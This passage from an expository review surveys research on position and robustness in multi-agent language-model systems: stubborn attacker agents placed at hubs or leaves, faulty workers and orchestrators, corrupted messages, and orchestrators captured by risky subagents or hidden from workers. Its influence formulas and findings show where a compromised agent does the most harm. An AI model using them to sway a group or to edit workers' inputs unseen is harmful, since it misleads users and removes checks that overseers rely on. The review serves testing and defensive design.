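| Opponents | The hub stands between them and most agents | They are elsewhere: calculate harmonic influence |
| Confirmation | One source is enough | Agents need several: use anchors that share readers |
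| Other routes | Agents get the message only through the network | Everyone can read it directly: put it in their instructions |
| Right answer | Known and stable | Unknown: let the centre explore |

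## Testing position with language-model agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from equations, simulations and experiments with people. Language-model agents could behave differently because they argue in sentences, and a persuasive message may have more influence than its sender's position would suggest. Two studies from 2026 tested the effect of position directly. Abedini and colleagues moved one wrong agent between the centre and the edge of small groups that discussed questions in ordinary language. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues put committed agents at different points in networks of 10,000 simulated agents, whose behaviour they took from language models.

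### One wrong agent in a group of six

Abedini and colleagues ran groups of four, six and eight agents, arranged either as a star or as a complete network. They used six language models and two sets of 100 multiple-choice questions. The CommonsenseQA questions test everyday reasoning, and the ToolBench questions test whether an agent can pick the software tool that suits a request, such as sending a text message.

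Every agent first answered alone. Over the next ten rounds, it read its neighbours' answers and reasoning and could revise its own. One agent, the attacker, received a randomly chosen wrong answer and defended it throughout. The attacker could influence the other agents only through its messages, because it could not change their instructions or the network.

To measure the damage, the researchers first ran each group without an attacker and kept the questions that every ordinary agent answered correctly at the end. They then added the attacker and calculated

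attack success rate = answers that start right and end wrong ÷ all ordinary agents' answers to the kept questions

Five ordinary agents answering 80 kept questions give 400 answers, so 260 switches from right to wrong give a rate of 0.65. An agent that was wrong from the start does not count as a success for the attacker. Without an attacker, only about 4% of answers went wrong on average.

In groups of six, the attacker's success rate was 0.65 at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a complete network and 0.24 on a leaf. The models differed widely, as these averages of the published results show:

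| Model | Hub of a star | Complete network | Leaf of a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Comparing an attacker at the hub with one at a leaf is the cleanest test of position, because nothing else changes. The complete network also changes what the ordinary agents read, since each now receives messages from four other honest agents.

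The hub attacker did best in 47 of the study's 48 combinations of model, question set and personality instructions for the ordinary agents, and was behind by only 0.01 in the other. The complete network ranked above the leaf in only 37. That ordering is less certain, partly because each combination uses at most 100 questions. If the agents in a group tend to change their minds together, the standard error on a difference between two positions is about 0.06, not much smaller than the average gap of 0.09 between the complete network and the leaf.

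The effect of position also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 mini was among the safest models when the attacker sat on a leaf, but an attacker at the hub succeeded 13 times as often. For Ministral-3-14B, moving the attacker from a leaf to the hub raised its success rate by less than half, because the agents gave way easily wherever the attacker was. Testing a system only with the attacker in a weak position can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

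### How closely the agents followed the averaging model

In each round, every agent also reported how likely it thought each answer was. Abedini and colleagues fitted the averaging model with priors to these reports and measured the fit by R², which is 1 when a model explains all the variation in the data and 0 when it does no better than a constant. The average R² across questions ranged from 0.85 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash.

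A flexible model can fit past data well and still predict poorly, so the researchers also fitted the model to rounds 0 to 7 and used it to forecast rounds 8 to 10. R² for these forecasts ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. This test is weaker than it sounds because the groups usually settled within ten rounds, so a forecast that opinions would stay where they were in round 7 might have done nearly as well.

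The fit still supports using these equations for small groups that answer questions with a few fixed options, but it is evidence about reported beliefs, not actions.

### Influence shares in groups of different sizes

An agent's influence share is how far the group's final average moves when that agent's fixed opinion moves by one unit. Abedini and colleagues derive this share for a stubborn attacker in a group of N agents, where every ordinary agent has susceptibility ψ. The attention weight, w, is the share of an ordinary agent's attention to others that goes to the attacker.

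Suppose the attacker's opinion rises by 1:

- If the attacker is the hub, each leaf reads nothing else and rises by ψ.
- In a complete network, each ordinary agent rises by some amount x. It reads the attacker with weight w and the other ordinary agents, which also rise by x, with weight 1 − w. So x = ψ(w + (1 − w)x), which gives x = ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w)).
- If the attacker is a leaf, the hub rises by some amount h and the other leaves by ψh. So h = ψ(w + (1 − w)ψh), which gives h = ψw / (1 − ψ²(1 − w)).

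Adding the attacker's own rise of 1 and dividing by N gives the three shares:

hub share = 1/N + (N − 1)ψ / N

complete share = 1/N + (N − 1)wψ / [N(1 − ψ(1 − w))]

leaf share = 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / [N(1 − ψ²(1 − w))]

The hub's share doesn't contain w because each leaf can listen only to the hub. A leaf attacker needs the hub's attention, and ψ² appears because the attacker's influence reaches the other leaves through the hub.

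With N = 6, ψ = 0.6 and w = 0.2, the shares are 0.67 for the hub, 0.36 in the complete network and 0.26 for the leaf. The attention weight w = 0.2 means each reader divides its attention equally among five neighbours.

The closeness of these numbers to the measured success rates of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.24 is a coincidence, because a share measures how far opinions move and the success rate counts answers that switch. An agent whose confidence in the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6 has moved a long way without switching. The share also includes the attacker's own opinion, which the success rate leaves out. Without it, the ordinary agents move by an average of 0.60, 0.23 and 0.11. The shares also depend on ψ and w, whose values here are illustrative. The experiment therefore confirms only the order of the three positions, which the formulas give for any ψ and w between 0 and 1 and any group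 of three or more.

The formulas also give the share of attention an attacker needs before its opinion makes up more than half of the group's average. In a group of six with ψ = 0.6, the hub attacker is already past that point, because it needs only a susceptibility above 0.4. An attacker in the complete network needs 44% of everyone's attention, and a leaf attacker needs 97% of the hub's.

Adding honest agents does little to weaken a hub. The table keeps ψ at 0.6 and divides attention equally:

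| Group size | Hub share | Complete share | Leaf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Very large | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Abedini and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the group size from four to eight. Larger groups generally resisted better, but the benefit was greatest where the attacker was already badly placed. The zeros in the last row also depend on readers dividing their attention equally. If an attacker is persuasive enough to hold 20% of its readers' attention no matter how many others they read, its share levels off at 0.23 in a complete network and 0.10 on a leaf.

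### Agreeable agents and sudden switches

A more agreeable agent should have a higher ψ, which in the formulas raises the attacker's share in every position. Personality instructions that made the ordinary agents more agreeable did help the attacker on average, but not in every position. With GPT-OSS-120B, they raised the hub attacker's success from 0.21 to 0.95 but lowered the attacker's success in the complete network from 0.14 to 0.05. GPT-5 mini showed the same pattern, and leaf attackers also did worse against more agreeable agents with both models.

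A likely explanation is that agreeable agents follow the majority. In a complete network, the majority is right, so an agreeable agent sticks with its honest colleagues. A leaf in a star reads only the hub, so it has no majority to follow. The linear model could reproduce this difference only if agreeable agents also gave a lone dissenter less attention. If the explanation is right, instructing workers to be cooperative is fairly safe when they read one another, but dangerous when all their information comes through one agent.

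Individual runs can be far more abrupt than the averages. In one example with Gemini 3 Flash, all five ordinary agents correctly chose a text-messaging tool, while an attacker on a leaf backed a tool called petFood. The hub switched to petFood in the first round of discussion, and the other four agents followed in the second. All five still chose it in round ten, with at least 98% confidence. The attacker was able to convert the whole group from a leaf, its weakest position, because it converted the hub first. An average leaf success rate of 0.24 can therefore include questions on which the whole group fails, and a designer who cares about the worst case should look at how often that happens.

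The study leaves two gaps for someone who wants to place an anchor. The stubborn agent was always wrong, so the experiments measure the harm from a compromised hub but not the benefit of a correct one. The experiments also never included more than one stubborn agent, so they don't test the earlier results on opponents.

### Overturning a convention among 10,000 agents

Passaro and colleagues studied much larger groups with a simpler task, the naming game. Two neighbouring agents each say one of two words, such as "young" or "old". They score points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions and uses them to choose its next word. Over many rounds, a population usually settles on one word without being told to.

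Running 10,000 live language models through this game would cost too much, so the researchers used policies that Flint and colleagues had extracted from four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy is a table that gives the model's probability of saying each word in each of the 1,365 possible memory states. The agents behave as the models would in this game, but they can't argue or explain.

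To test how easily a convention falls, the researchers started every ordinary agent with a memory full of one word. They then committed some agents to always saying the other word. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention in at least half of runs. For each of 11 word pairs, in both directions, the researchers put the committed agents at the best-connected, least connected or random positions. They used two kinds of network. In the first, a few agents had up to 100 links while about half had four or five. In the second, nearly all agents had about the same number of links.

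| Network | Committed agents placed at | Median critical fraction | Mean critical fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hubs (average degree 8.64) | Hubs | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| | Random positions | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| | Low-degree positions | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| Nearly equal degrees (average 4.76) | Hubs | 6.4% | 14.5% |
| | Random positions | 12.8% | 19.0% |
| | Low-degree positions | 15.4% | 21.3% |

In the network with large hubs, 260 committed agents at the hubs typically had the same effect as 1,600 at random positions or 3,490 at low-degree ones. Placement at hubs never required more committed agents than random placement, which never required more than placement at low-degree positions. The differences were much smaller in the second network, where the best-connected agents had less of an advantage.

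The results for individual words varied widely around the medians. With QwQ-32B, overturning one of the two words in the young/old pair required committed agents to make up 97.7% of the population even when they were placed at the hubs, and 100% when they were placed at low-degree positions. Overturning the other word required less than 0.1% at the hubs. Position therefore matters most when the models have no overwhelming preference. A few of the conventions were so weak that they collapsed without any committed agents.

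The share of stubborn agents needed to overturn the population's preferred convention also depended on the shape of the network. With Phi-4 and stubborn agents placed at random, the share was 28.8% when everyone could meet everyone and 12.8% when each agent had four fixed neighbours. It fell by less with GPT-4o, and with Llama it rose from 23.7% to 30.7%. A test in which all the agents talk to one another can therefore overstate how robust the same agents will be in a sparser system.

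### Why hubs need fewer committed agents

One simple explanation is that hubs take part in more conversations. In these simulations, each step picks a random link and the agents at its two ends interact. An agent with 50 links therefore interacts ten times as often as one with five.

Passaro and colleagues do not make the following calculation, but the degree figures they give for the network with large hubs allow it. Every link has two ends, so 10,000 agents with an average degree of 8.64 have 86,400 link ends between them. The share that the committed agents hold is roughly the chance that an ordinary agent's next partner is committed. At the three medians, that share is almost the same:

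- The best-connected 2.5% of agents have an average degree of 54.8, so the top 2.6% hold about 16% of all link ends.
- A random 16% of agents hold about 16%.
- The least connected 34.9% have four or five links each and hold between 16% and 17%.

If the second network's degrees follow the distribution the researchers specified, it gives a similar result, with about 13% of link ends at each median. This suggests that a hub's advantage comes mostly from its share of the interactions, and much less from which agents it is linked to.

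The published means do not fit this pattern. In the first network, the mean critical fractions correspond to roughly a third of all link ends at the hubs, 21% at random positions and 17% or 18% at low-degree positions. Part of the mismatch comes from averaging, because each step down from the largest hubs adds fewer link ends, so a few words that are very hard to overturn raise the hub figure more than the others. But single word pairs can depart from the pattern too. In the easier direction of QwQ-32B's husband/wife pair, the critical fractions were 7.0% at the hubs, 21.8% at random positions and 39.0% at low-degree positions. These correspond to about 30%, 22% and 19% of link ends, so committed hubs had less influence than their share of interactions would suggest. The calculation is therefore a rule of thumb for typical cases.

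Passaro and colleagues compared how soon hubs and low-degree agents learned to coordinate while a population was still forming a convention. Hubs usually learned slightly earlier. As a control, the researchers reshuffled all the links before every interaction, so that agents kept their number of links but had no lasting neighbours. At a success rate of 80%, the hubs' lead was almost unchanged, so here too the explanation is how often hubs interacted, not which agents they were linked to.

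Lasting neighbours still mattered in other ways. Early on, when agents disagreed widely, reshuffling the links slowed low-degree agents more than hubs, because low-degree agents could no longer agree quickly with the same few partners. When Llama agents had to agree on "young" or "old", they always reached consensus on fixed networks with nearly equal degrees, but never when the links were reshuffled. The researchers did not reshuffle links when they measured critical fractions, so this control does not prove that interactions alone explain why committed hubs are so effective.

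The size of the advantage also depends on who starts each conversation. If the simulation instead picks a random agent and then one of its neighbours, agents with few neighbours take part in more of the interactions. In the network with large hubs, the best-connected group interacts about 12.6 times as often as the least connected under the first rule, but only about five times as often under the second. Passaro and colleagues compared how consensus forms under the two rules, but not how it breaks down. If influence depends on an agent's share of interactions, hubs should be less dominant under the second rule.

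This is a reason for auditors of real systems to count how often agents read a source, as in the complaints example, rather than how many agents have access to it. A well-connected agent that rarely speaks may be less dangerous than you would expect from its degree.

These results come from a simple game with two words, a memory of five interactions and a fixed network. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. Hubs on Moltbook changed from day to day, so an attacker could not rely on holding the same position for long.

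### Other experiments on position

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, also used the naming game, with live calls to Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran 432 simulations with groups of 16 agents and ten possible words. No agent was stubborn, and every agent had exactly three links, so none was a hub by degree. Some agents had high betweenness because they connected otherwise separate parts of the network.

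These connecting agents coordinated less successfully than the others in all eight networks. With a memory of ten interactions, an agent whose betweenness was 0.1 above its network's average had a success rate about 7 percentage points lower, probably because its neighbours on each side had settled on different words. A longer memory lowered their success further, since the agents remembered more of the conflicting evidence.

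This result is compatible with the earlier finding that connecting positions are influential, because the two measure different things. A stubborn agent in a connecting position pushes one opinion into both groups, while an ordinary agent there receives pressure from both and struggles to satisfy either. An orchestrator that reads from teams with incompatible conventions could have the same problem.

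Memory length can also change which network settles faster. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's more clustered networks settled about three times as fast as the others when agents had a memory of ten, but took more than twice as long when they had a memory of two. Passaro and colleagues kept memory at five, so their critical fractions may not hold for agents that remember much more or less.

The clearest evidence that a hub's power has conditions comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*. They varied how many sources each agent took in. A source's score for a given reader is its exposure to that reader multiplied by its standing in the whole network, which is higher if influential agents read it. The reader's attention then depends on a width, β:

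attention to a source = score^(1/β) ÷ sum of score^(1/β) over all sources

Suppose a reader has a hub with a score of 0.5 and five other sources with scores of 0.1 each. The hub gets half the reader's attention with β = 1, 98% with β = 0.3, and 25% with β = 3. The software shows the reader just enough sources to cover 90% of its attention, so with β = 0.3 the reader sees only the hub.

One test gave 24 agents different clues to a problem and put a confident but wrong agent at the hub. Widening the agents' attention raised the group's accuracy by 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same change raised accuracy by 0.61 in a 16-player deception game. When attention was narrow, larger groups did not dilute the wrong hub's effect, which agrees with the hub formula above. In a separate test with numerical estimates, narrow attention did almost no damage when agents ignored standing in choosing their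 sources. The group's error was 5.5, compared with about 42 when they took standing into account.

The software decided what each agent saw, so these experiments do not show how a language model divides its own attention. They are directly relevant to systems that select or rank messages before an agent reads them. A ranking that favours well-known sources can turn a modest hub into the only source that many agents read.

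Liu, Zhang and colleagues varied position in only one experiment, in which they moved capable agents instead of stubborn ones. Groups that mixed a stronger and a weaker model had to choose colours so that no neighbours matched. The groups ended with fewer conflicts when the stronger agents sat at the centre, and the advantage grew from 1.5 conflicts in groups of eight to 10.6 in groups of 50. The result suggests putting the most capable model at the hub, but the experiment did not test whether that model should be stubborn.

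Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, question an assumption behind the large simulations. Passaro and colleagues gave every agent the same policy, whatever its position. Baumann and Starnini instead told an agent how many accounts it followed and how many of them had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too. They queried one small model, Mistral 7B, 200 times for each combination.

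An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared, which is the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of those contacts had, while agents with 152 contacts reached that point at only 8% to 12%.

This partly offsets the earlier argument that hubs are hard to persuade. A hub with 152 contacts still needs more of them to persuade it, since 8% to 12% is between 12 and 18 contacts, compared with six or seven for an agent with 20. But under equal weighting, the hub would need about 45. If an orchestrator sees a count of how many workers agree, a fairly small bloc of mistaken workers might sway it. The study always chose its seeds at random, so it did not test whether a post spreads further when it starts at a hub.

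In the same measurements, the need for confirmation depended on the content as well as the agent. When one of three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared the one on gun rights with probability 0.82, but each of the others with probability at most 0.23.

### Designing a position test for a running system

The small-group experiment is a good template for testing a real system. A tester fixes the answer of one agent at the proposed position, runs a set of questions with known answers, and repeats the set with the fixed answer at another position. The test plan in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) offers useful comparisons. It places malicious agents at the nodes with the highest betweenness or the most links, at peripheral nodes, and at random. The tester also needs runs with no fixed answer, because groups make some mistakes on their own.

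The tester should try a correct fixed answer as well as a wrong one. The two have equal and opposite effects in the averaging model, but they may not with language models, which may accept a correct answer more readily because they can check the reasoning for it. If so, a correct hub would help more than a compromised one harms, which would change how much influence the designer should give the hub. A fair test of the correct hub needs questions that the workers often get wrong, since the hub can't improve answers that are already right.

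It helps to record both stated beliefs and final decisions, because a position can influence beliefs before any answer switches, and the decisions show whether that influence is large enough to matter. If agents see a summary such as "four of five workers agree", the test should present it in that exact form, because the count itself can change the response.

The number of questions matters more than the number of agents, because when the hub agent changes its answer, all the others can change theirs too. If each question counts as a single observation, 100 questions per position are plenty to distinguish a success rate of 0.65 from one of 0.24, but reliably distinguishing 0.33 from 0.24 takes about 400. Asking the same questions at every position can reduce that number, because differences in difficulty between questions partly cancel out.

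## Orchestrators as error filters and as points of capture

In the star-network experiments, a wrong agent did the most damage at the hub. In other experiments, a central coordinator made a team of agents more reliable. These results are compatible because an orchestrator can catch its workers' mistakes, but there is often nobody to catch the orchestrator's.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a worker's report is wrong with probability p, and the orchestrator catches and corrects a share c of the wrong reports. Suppose also that the orchestrator has a probability q of making a mistake of its own that spoils the answer. Then

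chance of a wrong answer = q + (1 − q) × p × (1 − c)

With p = 0.2, c = 0.75 and q = 0.02, the chance of an error is about 7%, compared with 20% for the worker alone. Raising the worker's error rate by 0.2 increases that chance to 12%, while raising the orchestrator's by the same amount increases it to 26%.

An experiment with a faulty worker therefore mostly measures how well the orchestrator filters errors, while one with a faulty orchestrator measures what happens when the filter itself is faulty. Much of the apparent disagreement between published studies comes from whether the faulty agent was a worker or the orchestrator.

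### Faulty workers

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of organising a team. In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat system, agents exchange messages as equals. In a hierarchical system, one agent supervises others, which may also talk to one another. The researchers tested two systems of each kind on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text. They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

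Average scores fell by 5.5 points out of 100 in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the sizes of these drops are mainly of historical interest. Hierarchical systems also lost the least in a smaller test with Llama 3.1 70B.

In these main tests, the faulty agent was always a worker, such as a coder, solver or debater, and never assigned tasks or gave the final verdict. The drops therefore measure how well the rest of the team filtered a worker's errors. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer.

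The detailed results fit that explanation better than a general advantage of hierarchy. One test with GPT-3.5 used inserted errors that left the code valid but made it do the wrong thing. A hierarchical system in which a judge reads two debaters lost 8.5 points. The other hierarchical system, AgentVerse, lost 23.2, the same as the linear system MetaGPT.

They also compared a four-agent star with a four-agent complete network on 50 mathematics questions. The star's accuracy fell from 36% to 30% or 28%, depending on how they induced the fault, and the complete network's fell from 28% to 20% or 16%. The star therefore lost three or four correct answers, compared with four or six for the complete network, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the star tolerates faults better.

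### Ordinary mistakes and the figure of 4.4

Agents also make mistakes when nobody interferes with them. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied these mistakes in 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a team structure. They report that errors grew by a factor of 4.4 with a central coordinator, 7.8 with agents that debated as equals, 5.1 with a hybrid of these two designs, and 17.2 with independent agents.

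These numbers are easy to misread, because 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. It is an estimate, from the text in the run logs, of how much extra work failures of coordination cause, with a single agent set at 1. A simpler measure compares final results:

failure rate of the team ÷ failure rate of a single agent

Kim and colleagues put this ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3. They report average success rates of 46.6% for a single agent, 46.3% with a central coordinator and 37.0% for independent agents. Dividing the other two failure rates by the single agent's gives 1.01 for the coordinator and 1.18 for the independent agents. On average, the coordinator did no better than a single agent, and it took 27.7 turns per task instead of 7.2.

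The comparison also favours the coordinator. In the independent system, a final step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them, so the gap between 4.4 and 17.2 mostly reflects the effect of checking. A fairer comparison is with debate among equals, which had a higher amplification figure than central coordination but a slightly better success rate, 47.7%.

The researchers then tested whether amplification predicts performance, using a regression that also included the model's capability, the number of tools and other features of the team. An increase of one standard deviation in amplification was associated with a success rate about 1.4 percentage points higher, the opposite of the expected direction, but this effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.658). Amplification was associated with lower performance on tasks where a single agent already did well (p = 0.022),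 but this result is not significant after correcting for testing 19 coefficients at once.

A regression with only capability, tools and number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in configurations not used to fit it. Adding all the other terms, including amplification, raised this to 37.3%. The test was unlikely to isolate the effect of amplification, because the researchers measured it only once per structure. This gave the regression just five distinct values, and the five structures differ in many other ways.

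The kinds of mistakes agents made are better evidence of filtering. The rate at which agents failed to use facts the team had already established was 8.3% with a central coordinator and 24.1% when they worked independently. Contradictions were also less common with a coordinator, at 9.1% compared with 16.8%.

Whether a coordinator helps depends on the task. On financial analysis, a coordinator raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because different agents could examine news, company filings and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in a Minecraft environment, where each step depends on the last, it lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. In one of these tasks, a single agent working alone looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The coordinator assigned the recipe lookup and the inventory check to separate agents, although the lookup was instant and every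 agent could see the inventory.

A result from a web-browsing benchmark complicates the earlier suggestion that the most capable model belongs at the hub. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator beat teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. In the formula above, reducing p can help more than increasing c.

### Lost messages and a second route

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, introduced faults into the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. They dropped some messages, delayed others, and delivered others incomplete, out of date or altered. Across 100 tasks, flat systems succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for sequential systems and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

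The systems' names don't show how they differed, so this result looks more like a reversal of the one with faulty workers than it is. The sequential system was a chain from a planner to a worker, then a verifier, then a decision agent. The flat system was the same chain with an extra link that carried the worker's evidence straight to the decision agent. The hierarchical system had one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor had no other report to compare.

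Five of the six kinds of fault in the main test affected the evidence after it left the worker, which is where the extra link helps. When the message carrying that evidence went missing, the flat system's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the others'. The difference was less than one point when the fault occurred before the evidence reached the extra link. The study is therefore good evidence for a second route but little evidence about supervisors, because it didn't test a supervisor that had one.

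Switching to the flat structure made between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs succeed, while switching the language model did so for only 0.2% to 4.5%.

A second route helps only if it avoids the fault. In a follow-up test, Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence on every route, and all 18 flat runs failed. The extra link also did little about silent failures, in which a run continues without an error signal and ends with a wrong result. These made up 51.6% of the flat system's remaining failures, compared with about 18% in the other two systems. An orchestrator that receives two copies of the same incomplete report may become more confident in it.

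### Faults above the workers

Huang and colleagues ran a few smaller tests with the fault higher in the hierarchy. In AgentVerse, a planner sets the approach, a solver works out the answer and a critic reviews it. The table gives AgentVerse's accuracy on the 50 mathematics questions, with the number of correct answers in brackets.

| Faulty agents | Errors inserted into messages | Instructions rewritten |
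|---|---|---|
| None | 28% (14) | 28% (14) |
| Solver | 20% (10) | 16% (8) |
| Solver and critic | 14% (7) | 14% (7) |
| Solver and planner | 12% (6) | 2% (1) |

A faulty planner did more harm than a faulty critic under both methods, but with inserted errors the difference was a single question. The gap was larger with rewritten instructions, seven correct answers against one, but 50 questions is a small test. The planner was also never faulty on its own, so the table shows only how much harm a bad plan adds when the solver is already unreliable.

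Two programming tests showed the same pattern. In a system called Camel, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out. The team scored 25.3 when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3 when the other one was. In MetaGPT, the team scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. These gaps amount to seven or eight problems out of 164. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent whose role is to follow instructions struggles to recognise bad ones.

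None of these agents is a full orchestrator that both assigns the work and combines the results. The planner comes closest, and nobody above it compares several versions of the plan. A worker's wrong answer may be compared with a better one further up, but if the plan is wrong, every worker still receives it as the definition of the job.

### Capture from below

An orchestrator can also fail because of something a worker tells it. A worker can persuade a hub without controlling it, and this is hard only if the hub blends its sources. An orchestrator that picks one report and acts on it gives that report all the weight. Adding workers then protects the orchestrator only if doing so makes the orchestrator more likely to pick a good report.

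*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain et al., 2026) looked for this pattern in 147 logs of runs without an attacker and reported it in 78 of them (53%). That count probably overstates how often orchestrators trust workers, because some of the logs come from single-agent systems. The paper's main example also shows a different problem, since the orchestrator planned four steps of research and then answered without carrying out any of them. The logs do show that agents often give confident answers without doing the supporting work, and an unchecked report may contain such answers.

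The researchers then introduced false content into a ten-agent system that included a reviewer, a critic and a final validator. Every type of attack succeeded in more than 60% of runs, and the system recovered in at most 22%. Reviewers late in the process therefore gave little protection once an earlier agent had accepted the false content.

Bappy and colleagues found that results varied little among the three models they tested, and they conclude that vulnerability depends on the architecture alone. That conclusion is too strong, because their formal argument leaves the model out of the formula and so isn't evidence that the model doesn't matter. The next study found large differences between models in the same software.

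*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether orchestrators choose whom to trust by evidence or by name. In each task, an orchestrator could consult four subagents, three that worked for the user and one that had a careless or harmful goal. The orchestrator saw a label for each subagent, such as its model or its model family (the developer's line of models it belongs to). It could not change files itself, so harm could happen only through a subagent it had authorised.

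When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still followed the advice, or let the risky subagent do the work, 72.0% of the time. That is an average over 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness, the software that runs the agents and passes messages between them. Within one harness, the rate ranged from 48.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol to 100% for Kimi-K2.6. These rates cover only runs with a contradiction, so 72.0% is not the share of all runs that went wrong. The risky subagent kept control after a contradiction in 760 of the study's 27,826 valid runs.

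Labels had a strong effect on whom the orchestrator consulted. With truthful family labels, it obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks. With reversed labels, which made outsiders appear to belong to the orchestrator's own family and relatives appear to be outsiders, it did so in 74.6%. The effect on actions was much smaller. The risky response determined the action in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. In the examples Mao and colleagues print, the mix of models changes along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

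In tasks where at least one subagent gave unsafe advice, requiring the orchestrator to consult all four subagents cut the adoption of that advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. But the share of these tasks in which the risk spread further fell by only about five percentage points, from 28.6%. The extra responses often agreed with the risky one. The share of tasks with evidence supporting it rose from 39.0% to 64.5%, while the share with evidence against it rose from 16.2% to 35.2%. When one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

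An orchestrator can have a low rate of actual harm and still weigh evidence badly. In the harness used to test all eight orchestrators, the two Kimi models ended with the least harm but had the highest rates of following contradicted advice. Something else in the process must have kept harm low, and it might not do so on a different set of tasks.

The researchers tried three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in three harnesses:

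- Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, although harm at the end of the run rose slightly in two of the harnesses.
- Proving that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three, most clearly from 17.6 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale. A genuine label establishes which model wrote a report, and the report can still be wrong.
- Forcing a check before any action improved six of eight measures in two harnesses. In the third, it improved only two, because that harness often failed to deliver the safer responses that a check would need.

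A language model scored the runs, and it agreed well, though not perfectly, with human experts on a sample of 96. This agreement is adequate for detecting the large differences above, but less so for changes of a point or two.

### Orchestrators that workers cannot see

In many products, workers do not know that an orchestrator is selecting or rewriting what they read. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared groups of five agents with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. The workers received the hidden orchestrator's edits as policy updates from the system. A search of their messages found no sign that any of them had noticed the orchestrator.

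The study covered 365 runs and reports that groups with a hidden orchestrator scored higher on "dissociation", a score that combines the share of an agent's outputs that were private notes with counts of certain words. Among groups with detailed ethical instructions, the difference from a visible leader was about one standard deviation. Private notes made up 43.7% of the hidden orchestrator's outputs, compared with 21.5% for visible leaders. A simple explanation for that gap is that the hidden orchestrator's instructions told it that the others could not directly see its statements.

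The groups did not differ in the work itself. In a separate test, every group found at least one of three errors planted in a software specification in all 125 runs. Because every group scored the maximum, the test could not have detected a harmful effect. The scoring was also lenient. It looked for keywords and found some in all 60 runs where the specification had no errors, though fewer than when there were errors.

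The study has several limits, most of which Fukui acknowledges. All the main data come from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The finding about the orchestrator's private notes came from an unplanned analysis. Fukui registered the study after collecting the first half of the data. The study gives no good evidence that hiding an orchestrator makes a team's work worse.

A more practical objection is that hiding an orchestrator removes a possible check on it, whether or not the workers are otherwise affected. A worker that takes an edited message for official policy has no reason to question it and can't report that the orchestrator changed the wording.

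### Questions for judging an orchestrator

An auditor can start by asking what the orchestrator checks and what it checks against. Reading a worker's account of its own work is a weak check. Huang and colleagues found that a comment claiming a bug had been fixed could get wrong code accepted in all six of their systems. An outside test is better, but only for the errors it can detect. In one of their linear systems, which ran its code through a compiler, inserted syntax errors lowered the score only from 76.2 to 75.6, while semantic errors lowered it to 40.9.

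The auditor can measure how well an orchestrator filters errors by giving it reports known to be wrong and counting how many it catches. Obvious and subtle errors need separate counts, because an obvious error can make agents re-examine work they would otherwise have accepted. If the catch rate is 75%, testing about 75 wrong reports of each kind gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. The test should also include correct reports, since an orchestrator that rejects everything would catch every error.

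An orchestrator can also pass errors on. Incomplete messages deserve particular attention because they remain readable. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, 76.2% of the failures that followed an incomplete message were silent. A simple program can check that a report contains every required item before the orchestrator reads it. In one set of runs, checking the evidence and fetching a fresh copy when something was missing raised success from 55.6% to 100%. Forwarding the faulty message again would not have helped.

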